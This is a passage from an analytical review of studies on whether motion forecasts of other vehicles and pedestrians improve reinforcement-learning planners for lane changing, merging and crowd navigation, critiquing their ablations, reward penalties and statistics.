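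| Near-collision rate (% of steps) | I-80, agree | I-80, conflict | US-101, agree | US-101, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 7.312 | 16.094 | 2.099 | 4.650 |
| Written rules | 7.235 | 15.435 | 9.323 | 14.998 |
| Imitation, present only | 7.252 | 15.460 | 9.308 | 14.978 |
| Imitation, past and present | 7.230 | 15.440 | 9.322 | 14.900 |
| Imitation, past, present and forecast | 7.087 | 15.396 | 9.271 | 14.982 |
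| PMP-DRL (reinforcement learning, with forecast) | 7.142 | 15.869 | 9.081 | 14.728 |

Adding the forecast to the imitation learner lowered the near-collision rate in three of the four columns and raised it in the other. The average change was a fall of 0.04 percentage points, and even the largest change, 0.14 points, is very small. The I-80 test recording contains about 1.5 million vehicle positions, so 0.14% of them is at most about 2,200 time steps. Just 22 cars could produce that many if each spent ten seconds too close to a neighbour. Chowdhury and colleagues give no error margins and don't mention repeating the training.

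This comparison is also weak, because it doesn't involve reinforcement learning. The imitation learners are trained to copy written rules that use no forecast, so a perfect copy would have the same near-collision rate as the rules, with or without predicted maps. A planner that learns from rewards could, in principle, use the forecast better, but Chowdhury and colleagues didn't train PMP-DRL without the forecast.

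Chowdhury and colleagues report much larger gains in comfort. They call a step uncomfortable if the planner's decision jumps by more than one level, such as from accelerating straight to braking. The share of uncomfortable steps is 34 to 52 percentage points lower with PMP-DRL than with the second planner, and they attribute this to prediction. In the imitation learners, however, adding the forecast lowered the share by only 14.5 and 3.8 points on I-80 and 2.6 and 0.6 points on US-101. The rest of the fall, between 20 and 51 points, came with the switch to reinforcement learning.

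Even that part is doubtful, because PMP-DRL's speed choices during testing may have been practically random. Its four speed options are accelerate, cruise, decelerate and brake. If the planner picked one at random at every step, six of the 16 equally likely pairs of successive choices would be more than one level apart, making 37.5% of steps uncomfortable. PMP-DRL's published figures all lie between 37.3% and 37.7%, on both motorways, in both kinds of situation and at every stage of training. One possible explanation is that someone left the random exploration used in training switched on, though the match may be a coincidence.

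### What the near-collision rate hides

If PMP-DRL did choose its speed at random, it is worrying that its near-collision rate is about the same as the other planners'. The most likely reason is that the measure hardly depends on what the planner does. The measure projects positions only 0.1 s ahead, so choosing a speed 1 m/s higher moves the ego vehicle's projected position by 10 cm.

Suppose the ego vehicle pulls out in front of a car that is 15 m behind and 5 m/s faster. A tenth of a second later the distance is 14.5 m, so the measure counts the step as safe. If neither vehicle changes speed, the car enters the 4.9 m danger zone about two seconds after the lane change. The measure then records the near-collision against later decisions, when it may be too late to prevent it. A 3 s forecast is meant to improve decisions like the original lane change, which the measure counts as safe.

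The measure also gives most weight to slow queues. A car that creeps along just inside the danger zone for a minute adds 600 near-collision steps, while one that closes in at 5 m/s and hits the ego vehicle adds about ten. It is unclear whether each test step starts from the position the ego vehicle reached through its own decisions or from the human driver's recorded position. If it starts from the recorded position, a bad decision could never develop into a near-collision.

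The US-101 results also suggest a problem with the test. All the planners, including the rule-based one, have three to four and a half times the near-collision rate of human drivers there, but about the same rate as human drivers on I-80. Such different planners seem unlikely to all drive this badly on one motorway, so a fault in the simulation or in the human figures would better explain the results. Chowdhury and colleagues don't discuss US-101 when they conclude that PMP-DRL has fewer near-collisions than human drivers.

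Log replay can overstate or understate the risk of collision. The recorded cars don't react to the ego vehicle, so a car behind it may drive straight through it where a real driver would have braked, creating near-collisions that would not happen on the road. If the original driver braked and the car behind did too, that car still brakes in the replay even when the planner keeps going, which leaves more space than there would really be. Forecasting is also easier than on the road, because nothing the ego vehicle does can make the forecasts wrong. PMP-DRL also loses reward whenever it departs from the human driver's path, even if the forecast shows a safer one.

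Qu, Chen and Labi (2026), in *Jev with Foresight*, used the same NGSIM recordings in a more demanding test that measured actual collisions over whole episodes. Other cars follow their recordings until the ego vehicle gets too close in front of them, and then a standard car-following model controls them. The planner uses Jev, a general-purpose language model that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of answers, here up to five manoeuvres. The planner did not learn by reinforcement. With only a text description of the traffic, it collided in 48.2% of 500 episodes. With a learned 2 s forecast for each manoeuvre it collided in 2.8%, and with a constant-velocity forecast in 1.8%.

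So these recordings contain many situations in which looking ahead prevents a crash, but the size of the drop is weak evidence of how much forecasts would help a reinforcement-learning planner. Without the forecast, Jev had to judge the danger from coordinates and speeds, whereas with it, a program calculated the result of each manoeuvre and gave Jev a verdict such as "collision", along with an instruction to avoid such options. Jev had never learned to drive from its own crashes, but a reinforcement-learning planner could have learned to make some of these judgements during training.

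### Testing each input under the same algorithm

In *A Hybrid Input based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Lane Change Decision-Making*, Gao, Qu and Chen (2025) varied only the inputs to the learning algorithm. Their planner, Hybrid-PPO, drives in CARLA among 100 cars that the simulator's autopilot drives at 24 km/h. The ego vehicle aims for 30 km/h, so it must change lanes to pass them. PPO chooses between moving left, moving right and staying in lane, and a conventional controller carries out the manoeuvre. The policy earns reward for moving forward and for reaching its destination. It loses 500 points for a collision and 10 for leaving the road.

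The full version has three inputs. Sensor data give the present position, speed, direction and lane of the ego vehicle and its eight nearest neighbours. An aerial image shows the surroundings. A transformer, a type of neural network well suited to sequences, predicts where the eight neighbours will be ten simulation steps later from their positions over the last ten steps. Gao and colleagues trained four versions of the planner:

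| Inputs | Success rate (%) | Collision rate (% of episodes) | Timed out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | 47.6 | 50.0 | 2.2 |
| Sensor data and image | 63.8 | 34.0 | 0.2 |
| Sensor data and forecast | 76.4 | 22.7 | 0.9 |
| Sensor data, image and forecast | 87.8 | 10.5 | 2.7 |

In this ablation, removing only the forecast from the full version raises the collision rate from 10.5% to 34.0%, and removing only the image raises it to 22.7%. Adding the forecast also lowers the rate when there is no image, from 50.0% to 22.7%. Some of the numbers must be wrong, since the outcomes add up to 98% for the version with sensor data and image and to 101% for the full version, but errors of that size would not change the ranking of the versions.

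The table can't separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the neighbours' past positions. The policy receives those positions only through the predictor, and Gao and colleagues didn't test a version that received them directly.

Still, the history probably doesn't explain so large an effect. Gao and colleagues recorded the predictor's training data at 20 steps per second, and at that rate ten steps last half a second. A car at 24 km/h covers 3.3 m in that time, and its current speed and direction, which the policy already had, largely determine where it will end up. The forecast may have helped mainly by supplying the result of a calculation that the policy hadn't yet learned to do. The version with sensor data alone crashed in half its episodes, in traffic no faster than a bicycle, which suggests that it was far from the best policy those inputs allow. More training might have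 narrowed the gap.

Chance is another possible explanation, because Gao and colleagues state neither how many times they trained each version nor how many test episodes they ran. With 100 episodes per version, the difference between 34.0% and 10.5% would already be too large to attribute to chance in which episodes were tested. An unlucky training run could still explain it, however many episodes they tested. Gao and colleagues show training curves for versions with and without the forecast, but don't state how early in training the two separate.

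### Removing only the forecast in motorway traffic

Few other studies of lane changing or merging isolate the predictor's effect. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) comes close by comparing two motion models inside a merging planner, which learns faster and earns more reward with the more detailed model. But these models forecast the ego vehicle's own path, so the result doesn't show whether forecasting other drivers' paths helps.

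*Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly. Its planner, KDDRL, drives on a 420 m stretch of three-lane motorway in the traffic simulator SUMO. One learned policy sets the acceleration every 0.1 s, and another decides every 2 s whether to change lanes. A predictor forecasts the motion of the nearest vehicle ahead in the ego vehicle's lane and in each neighbouring lane. Both policies receive the predicted distances to these three vehicles after 1 s and 2 s. Another module computes a suggested lane-change probability from recorded human behaviour and a standard lane-change formula.

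The planner collided in 3.4% of episodes with neither the forecast nor the lane-change module. Adding the lane-change module lowered this to 2.6%, and adding the forecast as well lowered it to 0.1%. If each episode covers the full 420 m, adding the forecast reduced crashes from one every 16 km to one every 420 km. The average speed also rose, from 157 to 159 km/h, so the planner didn't become safer by slowing down.

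The last step changes more than one input, because the lane-change module also uses the forecast. Fang and colleagues didn't test the forecast without that module, so some of the gain may depend on the two working together. They don't say how many times they trained each version. Decision timing also affected the collision rate, which rose from 0.1% to 0.9% when both policies in the full system made decisions every 0.1 s.

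The forecast also gives the policies information they don't otherwise have. The policies observe only six surrounding vehicles, including three leaders. To predict how a leader will move, the predictor also uses the distance and speed of the vehicle in front of that leader. When a car two places ahead brakes, the ego vehicle can therefore respond to the forecast before the leader slows down. Giving the policies that car's position and speed directly might have prevented many of the same crashes.

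Fang and colleagues describe the predictor as accurate, but its average error on recorded traffic is 4.39 m. If this refers to the 2 s horizon, it is a poor result, because a constant-velocity forecast would be that far off only if the leader braked or accelerated at 2.2 m/s² throughout, which is unusual in flowing motorway traffic.

The forecasts may be considerably better in SUMO. The predictor starts from a car-following formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, and a neural network then adjusts the result. The simulated cars follow the same formula with the same settings, so the predictor starts with a good description of how they behave. It would not have this advantage among human drivers.

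Fang and colleagues also tested KDDRL with a vehicle ahead that suddenly brakes to a standstill. KDDRL collided in 1.0% of episodes, compared with 24.8% and 24.1% for two reinforcement-learning planners without a learned predictor. But those planners also use different learning algorithms or decision intervals, and Fang and colleagues didn't repeat this test with KDDRL's forecast removed. The car-following formula also can't predict the programmed breakdown, so it can only help once the vehicle has begun to brake, when its falling speed is already visible to the policies.

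## Penalising predicted collisions during training

A predictor can also influence a planner by changing its reward during training. In a method that Ali Baheri and colleagues developed for motorway driving, the planner receives a penalty for the action it has just taken whenever the predictor forecasts danger. Because the predictor supplies none of the planner's inputs, the trained policy can drive without it. But the predictor's errors also affect the reward, so the policy may learn to avoid safe manoeuvres.

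### From a spacing rule to a learned forecast

The method builds on a planner from the car maker Ford. Nageshrao, Tseng and Filev (2019), in *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it with double deep Q-learning on a simulated three-lane motorway and checked its actions against a spacing rule:

d − T × v > d_min

Here d is the gap to another vehicle, v is the speed at which the gap is closing, T is 3 s and d_min is 15 m. A car closing on another at 5 m/s therefore needs a gap of more than 30 m. The rule already contains a constant-velocity forecast, because d − 3v is the gap that will remain after 3 s if neither vehicle changes speed.

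When an action breaks the rule, the safety check replaces it with a safer one if one exists. The planner also stores the rejected action, with a collision penalty, in a collision buffer. Ordinary experience goes into a safe buffer, and training uses both. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes the problem that the collision buffer guards against. As a planner improves, crashes become rare in its recent experience, and its network can lose what it learned about avoiding them. Nageshrao and colleagues report that their planner always ended up colliding when trained without the safety check, but converged after nearly 2,000 episodes with it.

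*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving* (Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues, 2019) adds a recurrent network that predicts the next several observations. The planner receives a penalty if any predicted observation breaks the spacing rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Density Network* (Baheri, 2020) replaces this network, which predicts a single future, with one that predicts three.

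### The algorithm with three futures

The policy receives 20 numbers describing the ego vehicle and the six nearest vehicles, and chooses among eight combinations of speed and lane changes. Its ordinary reward has three terms, for speed, lane position and distance to the vehicle ahead, each ranging from −1 (worst) to 0 (best).

The predictor is a mixture-density recurrent network. It reads a sequence of observations and actions and returns a probability distribution made up of three bell curves, which Baheri interprets as three kinds of driving behaviour. Each training step then runs as follows:

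1. The planner usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, and sometimes a random one.
2. If the result breaks the spacing rule, the transition (the observation, the action and what followed) goes into the collision buffer with the collision penalty.
3. Otherwise the transition goes into the safe buffer with its ordinary reward, and the network predicts three sequences of k future observations.
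4. If any observation in any of the three sequences breaks the rule, a copy of the transition goes into the collision buffer with the same penalty as a real collision.
5. The planner draws half of its training batch from each buffer and moves its value estimates towards a target y.

The target depends on the buffer:

- **Collision buffer:** y = r
- **Safe buffer:** y = r + γQ(s′, a′)

Here r is the stored reward or penalty, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the next situation. The collision buffer's target omits Q(s′, a′), so the algorithm treats every transition in that buffer as the end of the episode. This is correct for a real crash, but after a predicted one the ego vehicle drives on and may still have plenty of time to brake. The target then leaves out all the reward the vehicle earns afterwards.

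The word "collision" is also misleading, because the algorithm penalises predicted breaches of the spacing rule, which include following another car at a steady 14 m. Since the rule already covers the next 3 s, applying it to an observation predicted k steps ahead extends the total horizon to k steps plus 3 s. Baheri doesn't give k, the size of the penalty or the length of a time step.

The algorithm also ignores how likely each future is, so a sequence with a 2% probability triggers the same penalty as one with a 90% probability. The forecasts may partly reflect how an earlier planner drove, because Baheri trained the network on drives by that planner, which had no predictor. If it tended to brake late, the network could predict a breach that the new planner would have avoided.

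### What an early penalty changes

Suppose a lane change leads to a collision 20 steps later, and the collision carries a 1-point penalty. With a discount factor of 0.95, the penalty lowers the value of the lane change by only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 points. If the predictor forecasts the collision immediately after the lane change, the penalty applies then and lowers the value by the full point, nearly three times as much.

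Baheri and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9, which would reduce the delayed penalty to 0.12. The effect depends heavily on step length. Nageshrao and colleagues used one-second steps, so a collision 3 s away still counted for 73% of its penalty. With steps of 0.1 s, the same collision would count for only 4%. If the later planners kept the one-second steps, discounting preserved most of the penalty for collisions that a short forecast could predict.

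An early penalty can also speed up learning. In Q-learning, a crash lowers the value of the action just before it, then the value of the action before that, roughly one step at a time. A penalty for a predicted collision lowers the value of the lane change directly. This advantage should shrink as training continues, because the penalty for the real crash eventually lowers the value of the lane change too.

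The warning has to come while the ego vehicle can still avoid the crash. At 20 m/s, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 5 s and 50 m to stop, so if a stationary vehicle blocks the road 40 m ahead, braking alone won't prevent a crash. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) calls such situations irrecoverable and calculates how large a penalty must be to keep a planner out of them. For example, if the reward lies between −1 and 0 per step and the discount factor is 0.9, even the worst driving that avoids a crash loses at most 10 points in total. If the crash comes five steps after the decision that made it unavoidable, its penalty must exceed 10/0.9⁵ ≈ 17 points to guarantee that the best policy avoids that decision. If the penalty is applied at the decision itself, anything above 10 points is enough.

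In this example, making the crash penalty 1.7 times as large would therefore affect the best policy in the same way as an immediate warning, without any predictor. It wouldn't speed up learning in the same way, though. Lipton and colleagues trained a network to estimate the probability of an imminent failure and penalised the planner in proportion to it. They found that the timing of the warning mattered in practice. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart, the network in the training runs that went badly gave a warning only in the last five moves, too late to save the pole. In the more successful runs, it often gave probabilities between 0.1 and 0.5.

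Other papers weight predicted collisions differently. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) is close to Baheri's method. A collision at any point in a 3.2 s stretch of driving sets the return for the whole stretch to −5, with no later value added. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Neural Network Guidance for Lane-Free Autonomous Driving* (2026) divides the penalty by the number of simulated steps before the collision, because distant collisions are less likely to happen. A collision 20 steps ahead therefore receives 5% of the full penalty. *How to Brake?* (2025) has no learned predictor and uses a penalty that rises smoothly as the time to collision falls, from 0.05 at three times a chosen reference value to 0.27 at the reference value and 0.5 at zero.

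### The cost of false alarms

A false alarm can teach the planner to avoid a safe action. Whether it changes the best policy depends on the form of the penalty, as Ng, Harada and Russell showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). They studied reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to guide learning, and proved that the best policy stays the same if the added reward has the form

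F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, the potential, is any function that assigns a number to each situation, s is the present situation and s′ is the next one. The addition lowers the value of every action in situation s by the same amount, Φ(s), so their ranking doesn't change. Any other kind of added reward can change the best policy in some problems. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper, gives the example of a simulated bicycle that earned reward for riding towards its goal but lost none for riding away. It learned to ride in circles.

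A danger warning could take the permitted form if Φ were −P when the predictor gives a warning and 0 otherwise. The planner would then lose γP on entering a situation with a warning and gain P on leaving it in the next step, which discounting reduces to γP. The two cancel, so a false alarm adds no net penalty, while a real crash still brings its ordinary one. The sum is also zero if the warning lasts several steps. Baheri's penalty is not offset when the danger passes, so it can change the best policy.

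Suppose a planner loses 0.3 points for each step it follows a slow lorry, or 3 points in total at a discount factor of 0.9. Overtaking is safe and has no penalty of its own, but the planner loses 20 points if the predictor falsely predicts a collision. If that happens in 7% of cases, overtaking loses 1.4 points on average and remains the better choice. Now suppose the predictor produces three futures, each with an independent 7% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.93³ ≈ 20%, so overtaking loses 3.9 points on average and the planner learns to stay behind the lorry. Real forecasts of the same scene would not be independent, but checking three futures instead of one can still only add warnings.

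The two buffers can make this much worse. If 2% of all transitions trigger a warning and there are few real breaches, the collision buffer is about one-fiftieth the size of the safe buffer. The planner draws half of each batch from the collision buffer, so each transition there appears about 50 times as often as one in the safe buffer. An action that triggers a warning 2% of the time then carries the penalty in about half of its training samples. With a penalty of 20 points, this lowers the action's average target by about 10 points, compared with 0.4 points if the planner sampled all transitions equally. Oversampling greatly exaggerates the occasional errors of an unreliable predictor, but it does little harm if the same situation always gets the same label, as with a fixed spacing rule.

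Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on how much the penalty can reduce average reward in their own version, in which the planner still counts later rewards after a warning. If the ordinary reward lies between 0 and 1 and the best policy enters the danger zone with probability at most ε, training with a penalty of λ lowers average reward by at most λε. With ε = 5% and λ = 0.5, the value they used for Atari games, the limit is 0.025. With λ = 20 it would be 1, the whole range of the reward, and would guarantee nothing. Dense traffic is difficult because even the best driver will often be within 15 m of another car, which makes ε large.

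Thomas and colleagues train the planner partly on short simulated futures from several learned models. In theory, their method should judge each action by the worst outcome the models predict. In their experiments with simulated walking and running robots, averaging over the models worked better, and they suggest that the worst-case rule was too conservative and hampered exploration. Baheri's rule also uses the worst case, because one bad future out of three is enough for the full penalty.

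### Results on the three-lane motorway

Baheri trained three versions of the planner for 3,000 episodes each: one without a prediction network, one with a single-future network and one with the three-future network. The surrounding vehicles had randomly chosen maximum speeds and other settings. In training, the three-future version earned the most reward. Baheri then tested the versions 3,000 times with 6 to 24 vehicles. Collisions increased with traffic, and Baheri reports that the three-future version had significantly fewer.

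The size of the improvement is hard to judge because the paper gives only charts, with no table of collision counts. Baheri also doesn't mention repeating the training with different random seeds, so a lucky run could account for some of the difference. Baheri and colleagues had reported a similar result in 2019 for the single-future network, after 3,500 training episodes. Their description of the test doesn't make clear whether the prediction module was still active. If it was, what the policy had learned may not fully explain the drop in collisions.

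The reward curves are weak evidence about collisions. Lipton and colleagues found that their danger penalty raised the score in the Atari game Seaquest while the rate of lost lives stayed about the same. In Baheri's planner, the ordinary reward is never positive, so a longer episode cannot raise the total. The paper doesn't specify whether the curves include the collision penalty. If they don't, a version that crashes early could score better than one that keeps driving.

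If the collision results are reliable, they show that adding the prediction network helped, but the network changed training in several ways. It fills the collision buffer with many more dangerous situations, applies the penalty earlier and increases the total number of penalties. The three-future version may also warn more often than the single-future version, so its planner may have just learned to keep larger gaps and overtake less. Baheri doesn't report average speeds or numbers of lane changes, which would have helped to show whether it did.

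A useful control would apply the penalty in hindsight. Whenever a real breach occurred, the planner would copy the few transitions before it into the collision buffer with the same penalty. Lipton and colleagues label the data for their danger network this way. The planner would still get early penalties and a fuller buffer, but without a trajectory predictor and without penalties for predicted breaches that never happened. If it had as few collisions as the three-future version, forecasting would not be the reason for the improvement.

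The larger buffer alone may not be enough. Lipton and colleagues tried training more often on stored catastrophes without a danger penalty, but this did no better than ordinary deep Q-learning. They concluded that the planner needed to learn about the situations leading up to a catastrophe. Hindsight labels would also identify those situations, so this result supports early penalties more than it supports forecasts.

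### Two robots in a small arena

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with anticipatory reward in LSTM for Collision Avoidance* (Poulet, Guinand and Guérin, 2025) reports collision counts from a simulation of two wheeled robots in a 2.5 m by 2.5 m arena. Each robot moves at 0.25 m/s and decides once per second whether to turn left, turn right or go straight. Deep Q-learning trains the policy, which receives the positions and orientations of both robots and the distances to nearby obstacles. The ordinary reward is +1 if no obstacle is near, −0.2 if one is within 0.45 m and −1 if one is within 0.225 m.

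A long short-term memory (LSTM) recurrent network uses the last 20 time steps to predict where both robots will be one second later. The planner gains 0.2 points if the predicted distance between them is above 0.45 and loses 0.2 if it is below 0.225. Poulet and colleagues tried measuring this distance both as the Manhattan distance, which adds the separations along the two sides of the arena, and as the square of the straight-line distance.

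| Run | Predicted distance used in the reward | Collisions in the best 10,000 decisions | Collisions from decision 40,000 to 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 25 | 204 |
| 2 | Manhattan | 17 | 167 |
| 3 | Squared straight-line | 11 | 91 |
| 4 | Squared straight-line, repeated | 5 | 85 |

Collisions fell by 18% with the Manhattan distance and by 55% and 58% with the squared distance. At one decision per second, run 1 had a collision about every five minutes and run 4 about every twelve. The robots were learning throughout, so these figures don't show whether the gap would have remained at convergence.

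Runs 3 and 4 used the same settings and had similar totals, which suggests that luck doesn't explain the whole difference. But the table includes only one run without the forecast. Poulet and colleagues chose it as the best of their runs without the forecast, which biases the comparison against the forecast. But they also tried various settings for the forecast reward, so the runs with the forecast may be favourable examples too.

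The improvement from run 2 to runs 3 and 4 probably has little to do with prediction, since all three used the LSTM. If the thresholds of 0.225 and 0.45 stayed the same when the distance was squared, the penalty applied up to an actual distance of 0.47 m instead of 0.225 m, and the bonus began at 0.67 m instead of 0.45 m. This would have encouraged the robots to keep farther apart. A reward based on their present distance, with the same wider thresholds, might have reduced collisions just as much.

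The LSTM's predictions also added little to what a straight-line forecast would give. A moving robot always travels at 0.25 m/s and turns by at most 0.15 radians per second, so after one second it is at most about 2 cm from where that forecast would put it. The policy already had the positions and orientations needed to make the forecast. The improvement therefore more likely came from the reward than from new information about the other robot's movements.

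The arena resembles traffic only in that two moving objects have to avoid each other. It has no lanes, priority rules or high speeds, and predicting one second ahead would be of little use to a car that needs five seconds to stop. Both robots learn to avoid each other, whereas a driving planner can't train other drivers. The robots also have no destination, so they lose nothing by keeping apart, but a car that kept away from every predicted conflict might never merge onto a busy motorway.

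## How accurate the predictor must be: four predictors compared in a pedestrian crowd

In Poulet and colleagues' arena, a robot could barely depart from its straight-line forecast, so a more accurate predictor could improve the forecast very little. Liu and colleagues used a harder setting, in which a robot crosses a dense crowd. They trained the same planner with no predictor, a constant-velocity predictor, a learned predictor and an oracle. The constant-velocity predictor produced nearly all of the improvement in success rate. The experiment involves pedestrians, but it compares more predictors under one learning algorithm than any of the driving studies above.

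### One planner with four predictors

The robot crosses a simulated 12 m by 12 m area with up to 20 pedestrians. It moves at up to 1 m/s and detects people within 5 m. At every time step, the predictor forecasts where each visible person will be over the next five steps. The policy receives these forecasts, people's current positions and the robot's own state, and outputs a velocity. Liu and colleagues trained each version with PPO for 20 million steps and tested it on 500 unseen cases. An episode succeeds if the robot reaches its goal in time without hitting anyone.

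The learned predictor is the Gumbel Social Transformer (GST), a neural network that models how neighbouring people affect each other. Liu and colleagues trained it beforehand on walks recorded in the same simulator. They used two kinds of crowd. In the randomised crowd, people differ in size and top speed (0.5 to 1.5 m/s) and sometimes change destination on the way. In the uniform crowd, everyone has the same size and top speed, and nobody changes destination at random.

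Liu and colleagues also measured intrusion time, the share of time steps in which the robot is where a pedestrian will actually be within the next five steps.

| Predictor | Success, randomised crowd (%) | Intrusion time, randomised crowd (%) | Success, uniform crowd (%) | Intrusion time, uniform crowd (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 16.13 | 82 | 14.87 |
| Constant velocity | 87 | 7.00 | 94 | 4.49 |
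| Learned (GST) | 89 | 4.18 | 94 | 3.06 |
| Oracle | 90 | 1.70 | 94 | 2.97 |

Replacing the constant-velocity forecasts with perfect (oracle) ones raised the success rate by only 3 points in the randomised crowd and not at all in the uniform one. Intrusion time kept falling as the forecasts became more accurate, so they did change how the robot moved. In the randomised crowd, successful trips also took longer, rising from 14.0 s with constant velocity to 15.0 s with GST and 16.0 s with the oracle. In the uniform crowd the order was reversed.

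Even with perfect forecasts, the robot failed in 10% of episodes in the randomised crowd. Those failures must have causes other than forecast error, such as people outside its 5 m range, events more than five steps ahead, or a policy that was still far from optimal.

### Which differences exceed chance

A success rate measured on 500 cases depends partly on which cases the test happens to contain. If the true rate is p and there are n independent cases, the standard error is

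SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With n = 500, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points at a success rate of 67%, 1.5 points at 87% and 1.4 points at 89%. The standard error of the difference between two rates is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which is 2.6 points between no predictor and constant velocity, and 2.1 points between constant velocity and GST.

The 20-point gap between no predictor and constant velocity is therefore nearly eight standard errors, far too large to be explained by chance in the test cases. The 2-point gap between constant velocity and GST is about one standard error, and a gap at least that large would appear in about a third of such tests even if the two policies were equally good. Measuring this gap with a standard error of 1 point would take about 2,100 cases per policy. In the uniform crowd, the true rates of the three policies that scored 94% could still differ by up to about 3 points.

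If all versions faced the same 500 cases, the error could be somewhat smaller, because an unusually hard set would lower every success rate together. Calculating it would require each policy's outcome on each case.

The formula also leaves out variation between training runs, which more test cases can't remove. Liu and colleagues don't state how many times they trained each version. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average success rate of 86.1% with a spread of 0.6 points for Liu and colleagues' method, and 89.1% with a spread of 3.2 points for SafeCrowdNav, another reinforcement-learning planner. The spreads are probably standard deviations across training runs.

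Suppose the standard deviation is 1.5 points, between those two values. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of 2.1 points from training alone, or about 3 points with sampling error included. Chance could easily produce a 2-point advantage for GST, but the 20-point gap would still be more than six times the standard deviation.

### What else changed along with the forecast

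Liu and colleagues changed the reward as well as the policy's input, so the 20-point gap may not be due to the forecasts alone. In the versions with a predictor, the robot loses 10 points of reward for being where the predictor places someone one step later. The penalty halves with each further step, down to 0.6 points at five steps. The robot earns 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 20 for a collision. They left the prediction penalty out when they trained the version without a predictor, so that version lacked an early warning during training as well as the forecasts.

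Two more versions would separate these effects. One would receive forecasts but no penalty for entering predicted positions. The other would receive no forecasts but would lose points in training for entering places that, according to the simulator, people will soon occupy.

One of the planners in *SoNIC* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is close to the first of these. It has a similar network and the same GST forecasts as Liu and colleagues' planner, but its reward has no term for predicted positions. It succeeded in 92.7% of test episodes in a very similar randomised crowd, where Liu and colleagues' published policy succeeded in 86.8%, so high success rates evidently don't require the penalty. Intrusion time was higher without it, at 10.6% against 7.7%, so the penalty may mainly teach the robot to keep out of people's way. But Yao and colleagues also changed other training settings, and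 every planner they trained had a predictor.

Their 92.7% success rate is also higher than the 90% that Liu and colleagues reached with the oracle. An oracle shows how much a given planner and training method could gain from better forecasts. Better training can raise the success rate above the oracle result.

Forecasts may also have helped by supplying people's velocities. Liu and colleagues' policy receives each person's position but not their speed or direction. Its recurrent memory could in principle recover these, but the network merges everyone in view into a single summary before passing it to the memory, which makes it hard to compare a person's position with their position a step earlier. A constant-velocity forecast provides the missing velocities directly. Much of the 20-point gain might therefore come from knowing how people are moving now. Testing a version that receives velocities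 but no forecasts would show how much.

The design of the network also mattered. When Liu and colleagues tested the GST version without the part that models interactions between pedestrians, the success rate fell by 12 points in both crowds, several times the difference between the results with constant-velocity predictions and with perfect ones.

A robot experiment in *Multi-Transmotion* (2024), which used no reinforcement learning, also changed two things at once. Adding a learned predictor lowered the robot's collision rate from 1.93% to 0.39%. The forecasts entered the planner as extra forces pushing the robot away from people, so the robot gained both a forecast and a stronger tendency to keep its distance. But it also reached its goal slightly sooner, which suggests it wasn't just being more cautious.

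### A crowd that suits constant velocity

The simulated pedestrians follow a standard rule, Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance (ORCA). Each pedestrian chooses the velocity closest to their preferred one that avoids collisions with others nearby, so someone with free space ahead walks in a straight line. Liu and colleagues say this is why GST did only slightly better than constant-velocity prediction.

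*From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* (Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa, 2023) provides some support for this explanation. In a simulation with ORCA pedestrians, a constant-velocity predictor was more accurate than Social GAN, a neural network trained on recordings of real people. With real people in a laboratory, the best version of Social GAN was more accurate. GST was trained on simulated ORCA pedestrians, so it didn't face Social GAN's mismatch between real people in training and simulated ones in testing, but there was also less for it to learn in such a crowd.

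Liu and colleagues simulated pedestrians who avoid each other but ignore the robot, so that the policy couldn't learn to push through the crowd and rely on others to yield. This choice also makes constant-velocity prediction look better than it might among real people, because nobody slows down or steps aside for the robot. It probably also increases the advantage of having any forecast, since the robot has to prevent every collision with pedestrians by itself.

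Cars depart from a constant-velocity forecast in different ways than pedestrians do, such as by braking hard or following a bend. Constant-velocity prediction may therefore not be good enough at a road junction, even though GST brought only a small gain in the pedestrian crowd.

The closest parallel on roads is a rule-based planner, without reinforcement learning, described in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023). It simulates 15 candidate paths and picks the one with the best score, using constant-velocity forecasts of the surrounding traffic. Removing the forecasts lowered its driving score from 92 to 86 out of 100 in nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded traffic, in the mode where other vehicles react. The score combines collisions with progress, comfort and other measures, so the drop can't be converted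 into a number of crashes. This comparison didn't include a learned predictor, but a planner built around the same constant-velocity module won the 2023 nuPlan competition against 24 other teams.

### Giving the policy the uncertainty of the forecast

A policy that relies on forecasts can go wrong when people behave unexpectedly, so SoNIC, the main planner of Yao and colleagues, also uses an estimate of how wrong each forecast may be. It gets this estimate from adaptive conformal inference, which works with any predictor because it only compares earlier forecasts with what people then did.

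For each pedestrian and each number of steps ahead, the method maintains an error radius r. At every step, it checks whether the person's true position was within r of the earlier forecast. The radius shrinks by αγ after a hit and grows by (1 − α)γ after a miss, where α is the share of misses the designer accepts and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With SoNIC's α of 0.1 and a γ of 0.1, the radius shrinks by 1 cm after each hit and grows by 9 cm after each miss. These changes balance at nine hits per miss, so in the long run the radius covers about 90% of the errors. SoNIC runs three such estimates with different values of γ and favours those that have recently worked best.

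The radius can grow only after a forecast has failed, so it does not protect against the first unexpected movement. Yao and colleagues tested it on a real robot while a person walked around the robot and then stood still. The radius was large during the curved walk and fell almost to zero within about three seconds of the person stopping.

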